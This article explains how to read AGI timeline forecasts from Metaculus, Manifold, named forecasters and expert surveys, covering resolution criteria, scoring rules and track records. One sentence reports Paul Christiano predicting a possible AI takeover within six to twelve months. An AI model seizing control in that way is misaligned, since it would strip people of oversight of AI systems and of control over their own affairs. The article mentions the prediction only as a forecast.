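# Using prediction markets, forecasting platforms and expert revisions to estimate AI timelines

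## What platforms, markets and expert forecasters publish

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI with broadly human-level ability. Researchers disagree about what would count as AGI and when it will arrive. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone. Ideally it is a full probability distribution over dates, but people mostly quote a single year.

Continuously updated AI timelines come from websites such as Metaculus, which pool the forecasts of many users, and from prediction markets such as Manifold, where the price is read as a probability. Named people and small teams also publish dates with their reasons, and later revise those dates. Surveys of AI researchers are an older source. More recently, AI systems have also started making forecasts.

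### How Metaculus arrives at a date

Anyone can sign up to Metaculus and make forecasts. On a yes-or-no question, a user enters one probability. The best-known AGI questions are about dates, so users draw a probability curve over possible dates. The curve can have up to five humps, each with its own weight, so a user can express the view that AGI will come either within three years or not for a generation. If a question's range is open-ended, users can also put some probability beyond the last date on the chart.

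On that curve, the median is the date by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance of having happened, and the quartiles are the dates by which that chance reaches 25% and 75%. In mid-2026 the combined forecast of roughly 1,900 people on Metaculus had a median of 8 November 2030 for the first "general AI system", with quartiles in March 2028 and October 2036. The curve is lopsided, since the later quartile is almost six years from the median and the earlier one less than three. A second question, on the first "weakly general" system, had a median of September 2027 and quartiles in September 2026 and November 2029, so two newspaper articles published on the same day could correctly quote 2027 and 2030 from Metaculus.

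The platform combines the 1,900 curves into a community prediction, a median across users that gives more weight to recent forecasts. (This is separate from the median date, which is the date by which a curve reaches 50%.) Metaculus explains the method using an invented yes-or-no question with three forecasters. Alex gives 80% and Bailey 60%, so the community prediction starts at 70%. The next day Cedar joins with 20%, and the median drops to 60%. Two days later Bailey withdraws, and it drops to 50%. The published number has fallen by 20 points although nobody has changed their mind. When a crowd forecast moves, the cause may therefore be a change in who is forecasting rather than new information.

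Forecasts also stay in place until their owners update or withdraw them. The extra weight on recent forecasts reduces the influence of forgotten ones on questions that stay open for years.

Users get their scores once Metaculus staff settle the question under its written resolution criteria. As Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains, the score rises with the logarithm of the probability that the user gave to what happened, so exaggeration lowers the expected score. Suppose a user believes that an event has an 80% chance. Entering 80% earns 68 points if the event happens and loses 132 if it does not, an average of 28 points if the belief is right. Entering 90% would earn 85 or lose 232, an average of about 21. A scoring rule is called "proper" if the honest answer has the best expected score. On a date question, the score depends on the height of the user's probability curve at the date when the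 event happened. Metaculus averages scores over the time that a question is open, so early forecasts count too.

Forecasters on Metaculus don't stake money. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* says they are motivated by leaderboards, tournament prizes, the desire to be right and enjoyment.

### How a market price becomes a probability

Manifold is a prediction market, where people buy and sell shares that pay out depending on whether an event happens. They trade in mana, play money that can't be converted to cash, and each new user gets 1,000 of it. When a question resolves, a correct share pays one mana and a wrong one pays nothing. If a market stands at 75%, traders will pay up to 75 mana to receive 100 if the event happens. Someone who thinks the true chance is 85% will expect to profit from buying "yes", which pushes the price up, while someone who thinks it is 60% will buy "no" and push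 it down. People read the price where this settles as the crowd's probability.

That reading is less reliable in markets with little mana to trade against, where one large bet can move the price on its own. Users also write the questions and normally decide how their own questions resolve, with moderators overruling them only in exceptional cases.

Manifold's headline year for AGI is a mean, so it is not directly comparable with a Metaculus median. It comes from *AGI When?*, the market behind the large clock on the site's AI page. The market has a separate answer for each year and defines AGI as an AI that passes a demanding Turing test, in which judges try hard to tell it from human participants. The "expected" year on display is the average of all the years, weighted by their probabilities. A modest chance of a very late arrival makes this average later but barely changes the median. At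 one point, when the displayed year was 2031, a trader added up the probabilities for 2025 to 2029 and got 62%, which put the median no later than 2029.

Kalshi lets traders bet real money on questions about AI. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* reproduces the rule for one such contract, which pays if OpenAI announces by a set date that it has attained AGI. Polymarket, the other large real-money market, also lets traders bet on AI.

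### Calibration and the Brier score

A single probability forecast is hard to judge. If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance and it does not happen, the estimate may have been wrong, or it may have been sound and the less likely outcome occurred. A large set of forecasts is easier to judge because it can be checked for calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About 70% of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster rates at 70% will happen.

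Calibration is not enough, though. Suppose half of some set of questions resolve "yes". A person who answers 50% every time has perfect calibration and has told nobody anything. The Brier score catches this, because it also rewards a forecaster for moving away from 50% in the right direction. For one forecast it is

$$(p - o)^2$$

where $p$ is the stated probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 70% forecast scores $(0.7 - 1)^2 = 0.09$ if the event happens and $(0.7 - 0)^2 = 0.49$ if it does not. The average over many questions is the forecaster's Brier score, and lower is better. Zero is perfect, and 1 means complete certainty and complete error every time.

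Always answering 50% earns a Brier score of exactly 0.25, and staff at Metaculus point out that entering random probabilities earns about 0.33 on average. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 70% each time will average 0.21 (seven scores of 0.09 for every three of 0.49), which is only slightly better than always answering 50%. The score depends on the difficulty of the questions as well as the forecaster's skill, so comparing two people's Brier scores on different questions can be very misleading.

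To score a date forecast, analysts can treat its probability curve as a series of yes-or-no forecasts, one for each possible date ("will it have happened by then?"), and average their Brier scores. The result is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. Nobody can calculate a score for an AGI question while it is still open, so the evidence about a crowd's accuracy has to come from other questions.

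### Forecasters who publish under their own names

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, publishes dated timelines and plans to update them about every quarter. Its forecasts centre on a milestone it calls the Automated Coder, reached when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April 2026, forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his by a similar amount (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

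In August the group barely changed its dates, but it changed the reasoning behind them. Its model had relied on time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR of how long skilled humans take on tasks that a model can complete half the time. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that nobody knows which time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. They also noted that people disagree strongly about whether the trend is faster than exponential, and that the answer can change the predicted date a great deal. So they added two other methods, one based on company revenue and the other, which they prefer, based on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so they track uplift minus 1, estimate how fast it doubles, and extend the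 trend until it reaches the level they expect of an Automated Coder. As a hypothetical example, if uplift were 1.5 today and uplift minus 1 doubled every six months, uplift would be 2 in six months and 3 in a year.

With a named forecaster's forecast, a reader who distrusts the uplift figures can see which part depends on them. A crowd's median doesn't allow this because it has no single argument behind it, even when individual users explain their forecasts in the comments. However, a small team has no crowd to average out its shared mistakes.

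In November 2026, after a new METR report, the AI Futures Project updated its forecasts again, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano published predictions of very rapid progress, with a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz collected these predictions in *Quickly, There's No Time* and gave his own odds, slightly less than even, that AI would be able to fully automate AI research in 2027.

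Large surveys of AI researchers gather answers from many specialists, most of whom have no public forecasting record and never revise their answers in public. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND that language models drafted and researchers checked, describes the largest recent survey, which Katja Grace and colleagues ran in 2023. The median forecast for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey one year before. The median for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to deploy the machines, was 2116. Sarma and colleagues add that wording alone can shift answers about the same milestone by ten to fifteen years, so it would be unwise to rely on the exact year.

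The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP, which is closer to a standing panel and whose members include AI experts and superforecasters. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of high accuracy in tournaments on short-run questions. However, Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters had underestimated the previous 18 months of AI progress more than AI experts had.

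According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, the best AI systems built for forecasting now equal or beat top humans on traditional forecasting questions. It is still unclear how far that skill carries over to less traditional questions, such as when AGI will arrive.

### Different dates for different events

A reader who collects these forecasts gets something like the following.

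| Source | Milestone | Central estimate | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | First "weakly general" AI system | September 2027 | Mid-2026 |
| AI Futures Project (Kokotajlo) | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | April 2026 |
| Metaculus | First "general AI system" | November 2030 | Mid-2026 |
| Grace survey, in Sarma and colleagues | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2047 | 2023 |

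The LEAP panel's forecast is at the late end of the range. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean comparison of AGI forecasts, reports that the panel's median in April and May 2026 was 2050 for AGI that outperforms top-decile experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. Manifold's forecast falls somewhere in the middle. Around the end of 2025, The Information reported that Manifold traders saw even odds of AGI before 2036. If that year came from a headline average, the true even-odds date was earlier. The same article reported that Kalshi and Polymarket traders saw an 11% to 15% chance of OpenAI announcing AGI during the following year. That forecast is as much about the company's public statements as about technology.

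The earliest and latest dates are more than twenty years apart, but much of that gap reflects differences in the milestones being forecast rather than disagreement about AI. An AI could replace a company's programmers long before machines outdo people at every task, so a forecaster could consistently accept the forecasts in both the second and fourth rows of the table.

Some of these dates are also more current than others. A Metaculus forecast can change within the hour, and the AI Futures Project revises its forecasts every few months. The 2023 survey was still the most recent large one when Sarma and colleagues wrote in early 2026, so its 2047 estimate reflects what researchers thought before two years of fast progress.

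Some disagreement remains after all these corrections. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. Readers therefore need to check which forecasts concern the same event before deciding whom to believe.

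## Reading what an AGI question will count as AGI

The title of a forecasting question is a poor guide to the event that people are predicting. The resolution criteria can be much narrower than "AGI", and titles can change. An older copy of Metaculus' "weakly general" question is titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. Metaculus later softened the label but kept the tests much the same.

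### The tests behind Metaculus's two dates

Each of the two main questions lists four tests. A small Manifold market, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, copies the text of the second question.

| Question | Area | What the system has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general | Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal |
| Weakly general | Common sense | Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, such as Winogrande |
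| Weakly general | Mathematics | Reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of an SAT from about 2015 to 2020, using images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data |
| Weakly general | Video game | Learn Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms, with the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play |
| General | Conversation | Reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test that includes text, images and audio |
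| General | Robotics | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or an equivalent, from written instructions |
| General | Knowledge | Average at least 90% across the subjects in MMLU |
| General | Coding | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS at the first attempt |

In an adversarial Turing test, judges ask difficult questions designed to expose the machine. A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that takes common sense to interpret, such as "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big". The SAT is an American university entrance exam, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and APPS is a collection of programming problems.

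Both questions also require a single "unified" system. For example, the system should be able to explain its reasoning on an exam question, or describe its progress while it plays the game or builds the car. This rules out a bundle of unrelated programs, such as a chatbot, a game-playing program and a robot controller.

The question's MMLU requirement has become easier to meet. An earlier wording also required at least 75% in every subject, but Metaculus had dropped that clause by March 2026, as the copy stored in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* shows. A minimum for every subject is much stricter than an average, because a system that does well everywhere else could fail on one subject with faulty answer keys. Forecasts from before and after the change therefore concern slightly different events. The Manifold market is meant to follow the Metaculus criteria but still displays the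 earlier, stricter wording.

### Which tests AI has passed

Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, judged in February 2026 that AI had passed three of the four "weakly general" tests. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 the SAT, which left only the Atari game. However, the question requires a single model to pass all four tests, and these are three different models. A 2026 model could probably match all three results, but someone would still have to demonstrate that. Crediting GPT-3 is also generous, since it scored below 80% on Winogrande when OpenAI tested it in 2020.

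The Turing test is the hardest of these to settle, because the contest behind it, the Loebner Prize, has ended. No chatbot ever won the annual competition's silver medal, and *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* notes that the last contest, in 2019, had a dramatically different format. Metaculus has already had trouble with this. It opened *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) in September 2021 and resolved it as "Ambiguous" about a month later.

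The best substitute is an experiment by Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen, described in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. Nearly 500 people took part. Each judge chatted with a person and a model at the same time for five minutes, then had to pick the person. Judges picked GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it was prompted to play a particular character, and 36% of the time without that prompt. This is good evidence that a suitably prompted model can pass a short text-only test. It probably meets the Loebner standard, but Metaculus would have to decide that.

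GPT-4 comfortably beat the required SAT score, the 75th percentile, in 2023. But the question also requires that the model has seen fewer than ten SAT exams. Outsiders can't check this, because developers train their models on huge amounts of text from the web and rarely publish a full list of it. A strict reading of this condition could keep the whole question from resolving, even though nobody doubts that AI can reach the score.

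The remaining requirement is Montezuma's Revenge. Specialised programs mastered the game years ago, but the question requires a general system that learns it quickly. A 2026 result for a different game suggests what arguments to expect. In September 2026, an AI enthusiast called CozyBlaze got OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to complete the puzzle game Portal in about 24 hours. According to Tom's Hardware (*OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*), the game stayed paused while the model was thinking, and the model received the character's position as well as screenshots. The Metaculus question allows only visual input, which would rule out the position data. It also measures experience in real-time play, which leaves open whether pausing is acceptable.

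Details like these can make a large difference. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes this setup, in which a model can carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that the model scored 99.9% in a custom setup that preserved its internal reasoning between moves. If a question had set a pass mark of 90%, the model would have passed only in the custom setup.

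Two of the tests in the "general" question, MMLU and APPS, are still available. OpenAI reported an average above 90% on MMLU for its o1 model in 2024, so any leading model could probably pass the current version of that test. By early 2025, few of the best models had published APPS scores because developers had moved on to newer coding tests. Leading models are probably capable enough to pass APPS now, but if enough of its problems contain errors, even a perfect programmer would score below 90%.

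The two-hour Turing test is a much bigger step. Jones and Bergen repeated their experiment with 15-minute conversations, but that is only an eighth of the required length, and their judges used text alone. Manifold traders noticed the difference in length when the first results came out, although one still took the five-minute result as strong evidence that AI could pass the full test or soon would. A judge can also expose a commercial chatbot by asking for something its developer has trained it to refuse. Somebody may therefore need to build a special version for the test, and companies have little commercial reason to do so.

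Assembling the model car is probably the requirement furthest from what language models do well. The rules accept a single demonstration, or something similar enough, but the task needs a robot that can handle small parts and follow a long set of instructions. The question was still open in mid-2026, so Metaculus had not accepted any system as meeting all four requirements.

### How one requirement can set the date

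Because a system has to pass every test, the date depends largely on whichever test is passed last. Some of the tests have their own Metaculus questions, which show roughly how much time the others add. In October 2025, the median in Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) was May 2029. At the end of that month, the page of Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) listed the median for the "general" question as June 2033, four years later. MMLU and APPS are unlikely to explain much of that gap, so the robot test probably accounts for most of it.

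This comparison is rough. Only 175 people had forecast the Turing test, compared with about 1,800 for the "general" question, and the two tests may differ in their details. Also, meeting several requirements tends to take longer than meeting any particular one, even when they are all equally hard.

The same exercise gives a more surprising result for the "weakly general" question. In November 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) expected AI to learn the game in under 30 minutes by April 2026. The "weakly general" question allows 100 hours, yet its median was October 2027. One explanation is that a specialised program could meet the criteria of the Montezuma's Revenge question, while the "weakly general" question requires a system that can also chat and sit exams. A trader on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*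 was betting "no" because of both the game and the requirement for a unified system.

A worked example with invented numbers shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that a system will meet all the cognitive requirements by the end of 2028. If that happens, she thinks there is a 40% chance that it will also meet the robotics requirement by then. Writing $C$ for the cognitive requirements and $R$ for robotics, the probability that the question resolves by 2028 is

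$$P(C \text{ and } R) = P(C) \times P(R \mid C) = 0.70 \times 0.40 = 0.28$$

So she gives the question only a 28% chance, even though she thinks AI will probably be able to do all the intellectual work. If her probabilities for the end of 2030 are 90% and 60%, they multiply to 54%, which puts her median for the full question around 2030. A newspaper that quoted that as her date for "AGI" would misrepresent her view of AI's intellectual abilities.

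The example also shows which news should move the forecast. If a new language model raised her 70% to 95%, the question's probability would rise from 28% to 38%. A robotics breakthrough that raised the 40% by the same 25 points would take it to almost 46%. A crowd that forecasts the question correctly should therefore react fairly weakly to an impressive new language model.

The 40% has to be the chance of meeting the robotics requirement *given* that the cognitive ones are met. If the robotics requirement has only a 10% chance when the cognitive ones fail, its overall chance is 31% (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.1). Multiplying 70% by 31% would give about 22%, which is too low. The two kinds of progress tend to come together, so treating them as independent exaggerates the delay. However, the 28% could be too high, because it assumes that somebody stages the tests in time. If there were only a 75%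 chance of that, the estimate would fall to 21%.

### Who decides that AGI has arrived

Metaculus's AGI questions can resolve without a formal test. The "general" question can resolve through a demonstration of all four abilities, a "confident credible statement" by the developers that their system has them, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts he chooses. The "weakly general" question has similar rules but reserves the vote for disputes. Metaculus administrators also judge whether a two-hour Turing test was well designed.

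In both cases, the official date is when someone first publicly described the system and its capabilities, which may be well before the decision. This reduces the delay from a slow committee, but it doesn't help if nobody ever tries to build the model car.

A developer's statement can resolve either Metaculus question only if it is about the tests the question lists. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, speculating about when people would later say AGI had been created, said of GPT-6 Astra, "I think it might be about this model". That remark would not resolve either question. It is closer to what the Kalshi contract on an OpenAI announcement covers, but even there "might" is a problem, and Business Standard notes that OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials.

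Manifold's questions leave much more to individual judgement. A user, RemNi, created a series of markets on whether AGI would arrive before each coming year, defining it as AI that could in theory perform any intellectual task that a human can. RemNi later deleted the account. By April 2025, traders were being asked in a notice on *Will we get AGI before 2026?* whether the series should copy *AGI When?*, the Turing-test market behind Manifold's headline year. The trader who proposed this, dreev, admitted to a "huge bias" from betting heavily on "no". He thought everyone at least agreed that AGI would have to pass a long adversarial Turing test. Another trader replied that the test was "pretty useless", since many humans would fail it if the judges suspected them of being machines. People had already bet on these markets, so a new definition could have changed the value of their shares.

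Other creators hand the decision to someone else. The 2025 market on "weak AGI" required "industry experts" to agree, and a trader complained that such experts are biased. Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* relies on a formal Turing test, but if the result is ambiguous, the moderators can decide by consensus or cancel the market. The copy of Metaculus's question follows the original's criteria, so its traders also have to predict what Metaculus will do.

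The loosest design is a monthly poll that asks Manifold users whether weak AGI exists yet. It doesn't define AGI and specifies only that a "weak" system needn't be able to manipulate physical objects. A separate market uses the first month with a "yes" majority as the arrival date of AGI. Its creator argued on Manifold that this was more scientific than criteria chosen by a single person. When the market opened in 2024, a third of poll respondents already thought weak AGI existed, and the trend pointed to a majority by February 2025.

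A poll like this doesn't depend on a defunct prize or an old video game, but it measures how people use a word, which can change without any change in AI. Even a written definition doesn't remove the problem. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". According to the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, edited by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, the commentator Dean Ball thought Claude Opus 4.5 basically met this definition, while Cotra and others disagreed. A 2026 article in *Nature* argued that current language models already have general intelligence, according to ZDNet Korea's *튜링테스트는 통과했지만…AI가 사람처럼 생각할 필요가 있을까*.

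### The milestones that experts use

Named forecasters mostly avoid the word AGI and choose milestones tied to the effects they care about. The AI Futures Project's Automated Coder is an AI that a company would keep over its human software engineers, and it covers only coding. The Superhuman AI Researcher is a harder milestone because research also involves deciding which experiments are worth running. An AI company reaches it when it would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

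TED-AI, short for "top-expert-dominating AI", extends the comparison from AI companies to the whole economy. Sarma and colleagues trace the term to the researcher Ryan Greenblatt and describe it as AI that matches or exceeds the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. Like the other two milestones, TED-AI does not require a robot.

These milestones also form a rough sequence. An AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks should also be able to replace a company's programmers, so a forecaster who gives TED-AI a higher chance than the Automated Coder of arriving by the same date has almost certainly made a mistake. The same check doesn't work for TED-AI and Metaculus's "general" system, because TED-AI could exist before any robot has built the model Ferrari that one of Metaculus's four tests requires, and a system could pass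 all four tests and still be a mediocre researcher.

Automating most cognitive labour may be yet another kind of milestone, depending on what "automation" means. TED-AI could do almost all remote work if it had enough computing power, but businesses would still have to adopt it. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages: the capability exists, people use it in products and workplaces, and it measurably affects the economy or society. By their account, a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

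These milestones are more relevant to many decisions than playing an Atari game, but they are harder to verify. A company is unlikely to dismiss all its programmers to test whether it prefers the AI. Outsiders would have to rely on what staff say and how the company behaves, and the capability may exist internally for months before anyone discloses it. Metaculus's tests are easier for outsiders to check, and its date depends on public disclosure.

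A familiar abbreviation can refer to two different milestones. "High-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) is a common term in expert surveys. Sarma and colleagues describe it in one place as AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and in another as machines that outperform humans at every task, which is far more demanding.

### Do concrete criteria make platform dates too early?

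Sarma and colleagues think platform forecasts probably give earlier dates for AGI than expert surveys partly because of how the questions are written. A platform has to be able to settle a question, so it picks specific criteria that people can check. Meeting a short list of criteria is easier than doing everything humans can do.

This is convincing for the "weakly general" question, since a system could pass all four of its tests and still be unable to hold down an ordinary office job. Some people have the same worry about the harder question. In April 2026, traders on Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* put a 76% chance on the system that resolves the Metaculus question not deserving the name AGI. However, the market had only seven traders, and its creator will decide mostly by personal judgement, so the number means little.

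But concrete criteria can also delay a question's resolution. A system that can do every desk job still doesn't count if it fails the robotics test. Requiring a formal test can add a delay even after a system has the ability. An extreme case is the bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor on whether a computer will pass a Turing test by 2029. Under the rules reproduced in Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, the interviews last 24 hours in total, and only a test arranged by the Long Now Foundation counts, so Kurzweil would not win if a machine passed an equally hard test elsewhere.

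Questions about simple benchmarks can lag too. Metaculus' *When will AI achieve competency on multi-choice questions* (2020), a separate question about MMLU, was still open in August 2025, when its community forecast had a quarter of its probability on dates before 29 October 2024. Either some forecasters had forgotten to update, or they thought a model had already passed and nobody had resolved the question.

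The direction of the bias depends on what the platform question is compared with. Sarma and colleagues compare platforms with surveys, and their argument holds up well against a survey about *every* task, because building a model car is one manual job among thousands. But the "general" question could easily resolve later than TED-AI or the Automated Coder arrives, since neither needs a robot. Adding a few years to every Metaculus date as a correction would therefore be a mistake. Someone interested in the automation of office work might need to subtract some years from the "general" date and add some to the "weakly general" one.

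### Checking whether two forecasts concern the same event

A trader on Manifold once remarked that the gap between Metaculus and Manifold had closed and that both now gave the same year, "with different definitions though". Matching dates can hide a disagreement just as different dates can hide an agreement. Before comparing two forecasts, it is worth checking the following:

- Does either one need a robot or other physical work? If only one does, a gap of several years may be no disagreement at all.
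- Who does the AI have to match? A typical graduate, the top experts in a field and the staff of one AI company are very different standards.
- Does it have to do every task, most tasks or a fixed list? If there is a list, find the item that looks slowest and ask whether one system has to do all of them.
- Does the date refer to when the AI exists, when the public learns of it, when a company announces it or when businesses use it?
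- Who decides, and can they accept something "sufficiently similar"? If the rules name a particular test, check that the organisation behind it still exists.
- Which version of the wording did the forecasters see? A copied question may be out of date, and old forecasts may predate a change.
- Is each figure a median, a mean or the probability of arrival by a fixed date?
- Would reaching one milestone guarantee the other? If so, the harder one can't be more likely by any given date. If neither guarantees the other, a forecaster can put them in either order without contradiction.

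## Checking how accurate platforms have been on AI questions

Hundreds of AI questions on Metaculus and Manifold have resolved, but they cover narrower topics than AGI, such as benchmark scores, funding, new laws and chip prices. Most published figures on the Metaculus crowd's accuracy date from 2023 or earlier, when the platform was smaller and AI progress was slower, so they are a historical record rather than a measure of current accuracy.

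### Metaculus's record up to 2023

In 2023, Metaculus staff scored the resolved questions in the site's AI categories: 64 yes-or-no questions (10,497 forecasts from 2,052 users) and 88 questions about a number or a date (13,683 forecasts from 1,114 users). On the yes-or-no questions, the community prediction had a Brier score of 0.207, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. On the number and date questions, its continuous ranked probability score was 0.096, compared with 0.172 for spreading the probability evenly over the range.

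The staff were replying to a critic who had called the yes-or-no results "near chance", based on a score of 0.237 on a subset of the questions. A score of 0.207 is clearly better, but it is hard to judge how good, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster can score about the same on hard questions. To estimate the effect of luck, the staff assumed that the community's average probability on each question was exactly right and simulated the outcomes many times. The score was worse than 0.207 in nearly a quarter of the simulations. The results are therefore consistent with perfect calibration, but 64 questions are too few to establish it.

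The larger improvement on questions about numbers and dates is less impressive than it looks, because question writers tend to choose a range wide enough to cover unlikely values. Anyone with a rough idea of the answer can beat a forecast that treats the whole range as equally likely.

An outside analyst had earlier examined 259 AI questions on the site to see whether the forecasts tended to err in one direction. He used the community prediction from a quarter of the way through each question's life, because the answer is often obvious by the end. Of the resolved yes-or-no questions, 41 asked whether some development would occur by a given date. The predictions implied that 17 or 18 would occur, but 11 did. If the predicted probabilities had been accurate and the questions independent, the chance of 11 or fewer occurring would have been about 2.5%.

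So the crowd was probably expecting progress slightly too soon. However, these questions all ran for less than a year, and half ran for 77 days or less. Some developments also didn't happen for mundane reasons, such as nobody having tried, or a team having met the technical requirement but not sent the result to a journal.

This did not show up in the Brier score, which was 0.2027, almost exactly what a perfectly calibrated crowd would have expected with the same probabilities. A reader who wants to know whether a platform's AI forecasts run early or late has to check that separately.

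The analyst also looked at 16 questions with numerical answers. About half of the answers should have fallen between the crowd's lower and upper quartiles, but only two did, and both were counts of research papers. Of the other 14 answers, eight showed faster progress than the crowd expected and six showed slower progress. The crowd's main mistake was that its ranges were too narrow. In 2023, Metaculus staff also found overconfidence in the worst-scoring AI forecasts of numbers and dates.

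### Accuracy by time before resolution

An older breakdown of the site's track record gives the community prediction's Brier score at different times before each question resolved.

| Time before resolution | Score, all subjects | Number of questions | Score, AI | Number of AI questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At resolution | 0.092 | 1,710 | 0.198 | 46 |
| 1 month | 0.112 | 1,463 | 0.205 | 40 |
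| 6 months | 0.127 | 777 | 0.240 | 21 |
| 1 year | 0.145 | 334 | 0.254 | 13 |
| 3 years | 0.133 | 57 | 0.292 | 1 |
| 5 years | 0.278 | 8 | – | – |

The crowd did much worse on AI than on other subjects at every forecast horizon with more than one AI question. A year before the questions resolved, its AI forecasts were no better than answering 50% every time.

Metaculus also had a second aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction, which gave more weight to users with good records and pushed the result away from 50%. On the same 13 AI questions a year out, it scored 0.107. This suggests some users' forecasts were much more accurate than the median forecast, although 13 questions is a very small sample. On AI questions about numbers and dates, the Metaculus Prediction did slightly worse than the simple median.

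The five-year row has only eight questions, from all subjects. A crowd that gives 90% to something that doesn't happen scores 0.81 on that question, which adds about 0.1 to the average of eight questions. One or two such misses could account for most of the gap between 0.278 and the scores in the rows above.

Each row also covers a different set of questions, so the scores in a column are not directly comparable. Only a question that stayed open for three years can have a three-year score, and questions that stay open longer resolve "no" more often. If one in ten questions resolves "yes", someone who answers 10% every time will score 0.09 without knowing anything about the subject. The higher share of "no" resolutions probably explains why the score for all subjects is slightly better at three years than at one.

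### The Olympiad gold medal of July 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest for high-school students. Forecasters had spent years estimating the probability that an AI would win a gold medal before systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

Few people had expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) as early as 2025. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance and experts gave it 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. Paul Christiano had made a public bet about it with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) put his own probability at 8% and Yudkowsky's at 16% or more.

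A Manifold user turned the bet into a market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. It attracted about 2,900 traders, who were far more optimistic than either man. Soon after the market opened, one trader bet the price down from 58% to 40%. In 2024 the price jumped 20 points around the time of a retracted article about a silver-level result, and 30 points around the time Google DeepMind officially announced one. It reached 85% in early 2025, when traders were discussing OpenAI's new reasoning models.

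Shortly before the contest in July, the price had fallen to 45%. Public models were still poor at writing olympiad proofs, and there was little news of any company preparing an attempt. On 19 July, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 points out of 42, and the price rose to 93%. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) explains that the Olympiad certified only Google's result, because OpenAI had not officially entered.

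The traders were therefore less confident just before the event than they had been months earlier. This doesn't necessarily show poor judgement, because traders can react only to public information and the best systems are often not public. Mowshowitz's *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) quotes an OpenAI researcher who said that the result surprised many people inside the company too.

Mowshowitz also quotes a series of median dates for the gold medal, from a forecast whose source he doesn't name. The median was 2043 in July 2021, 2029 a year later, then 2028, and 2026 in July 2024. The forecast was 18 years too late with four years to go, four years too late with three to go, and one year too late with one to go. Looking only at the last median would make the forecasters seem much more accurate than they had been earlier.

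#### The dispute over wording

The market's price partly reflected traders' guesses about what the question meant. The market was to resolve "yes" if either Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledged that an AI had succeeded, but they had described different events. Yudkowsky had referred to "the technical capability existing by end of 2025", while Christiano's forecast was about an AI built before the contest that could win gold under its time limits.

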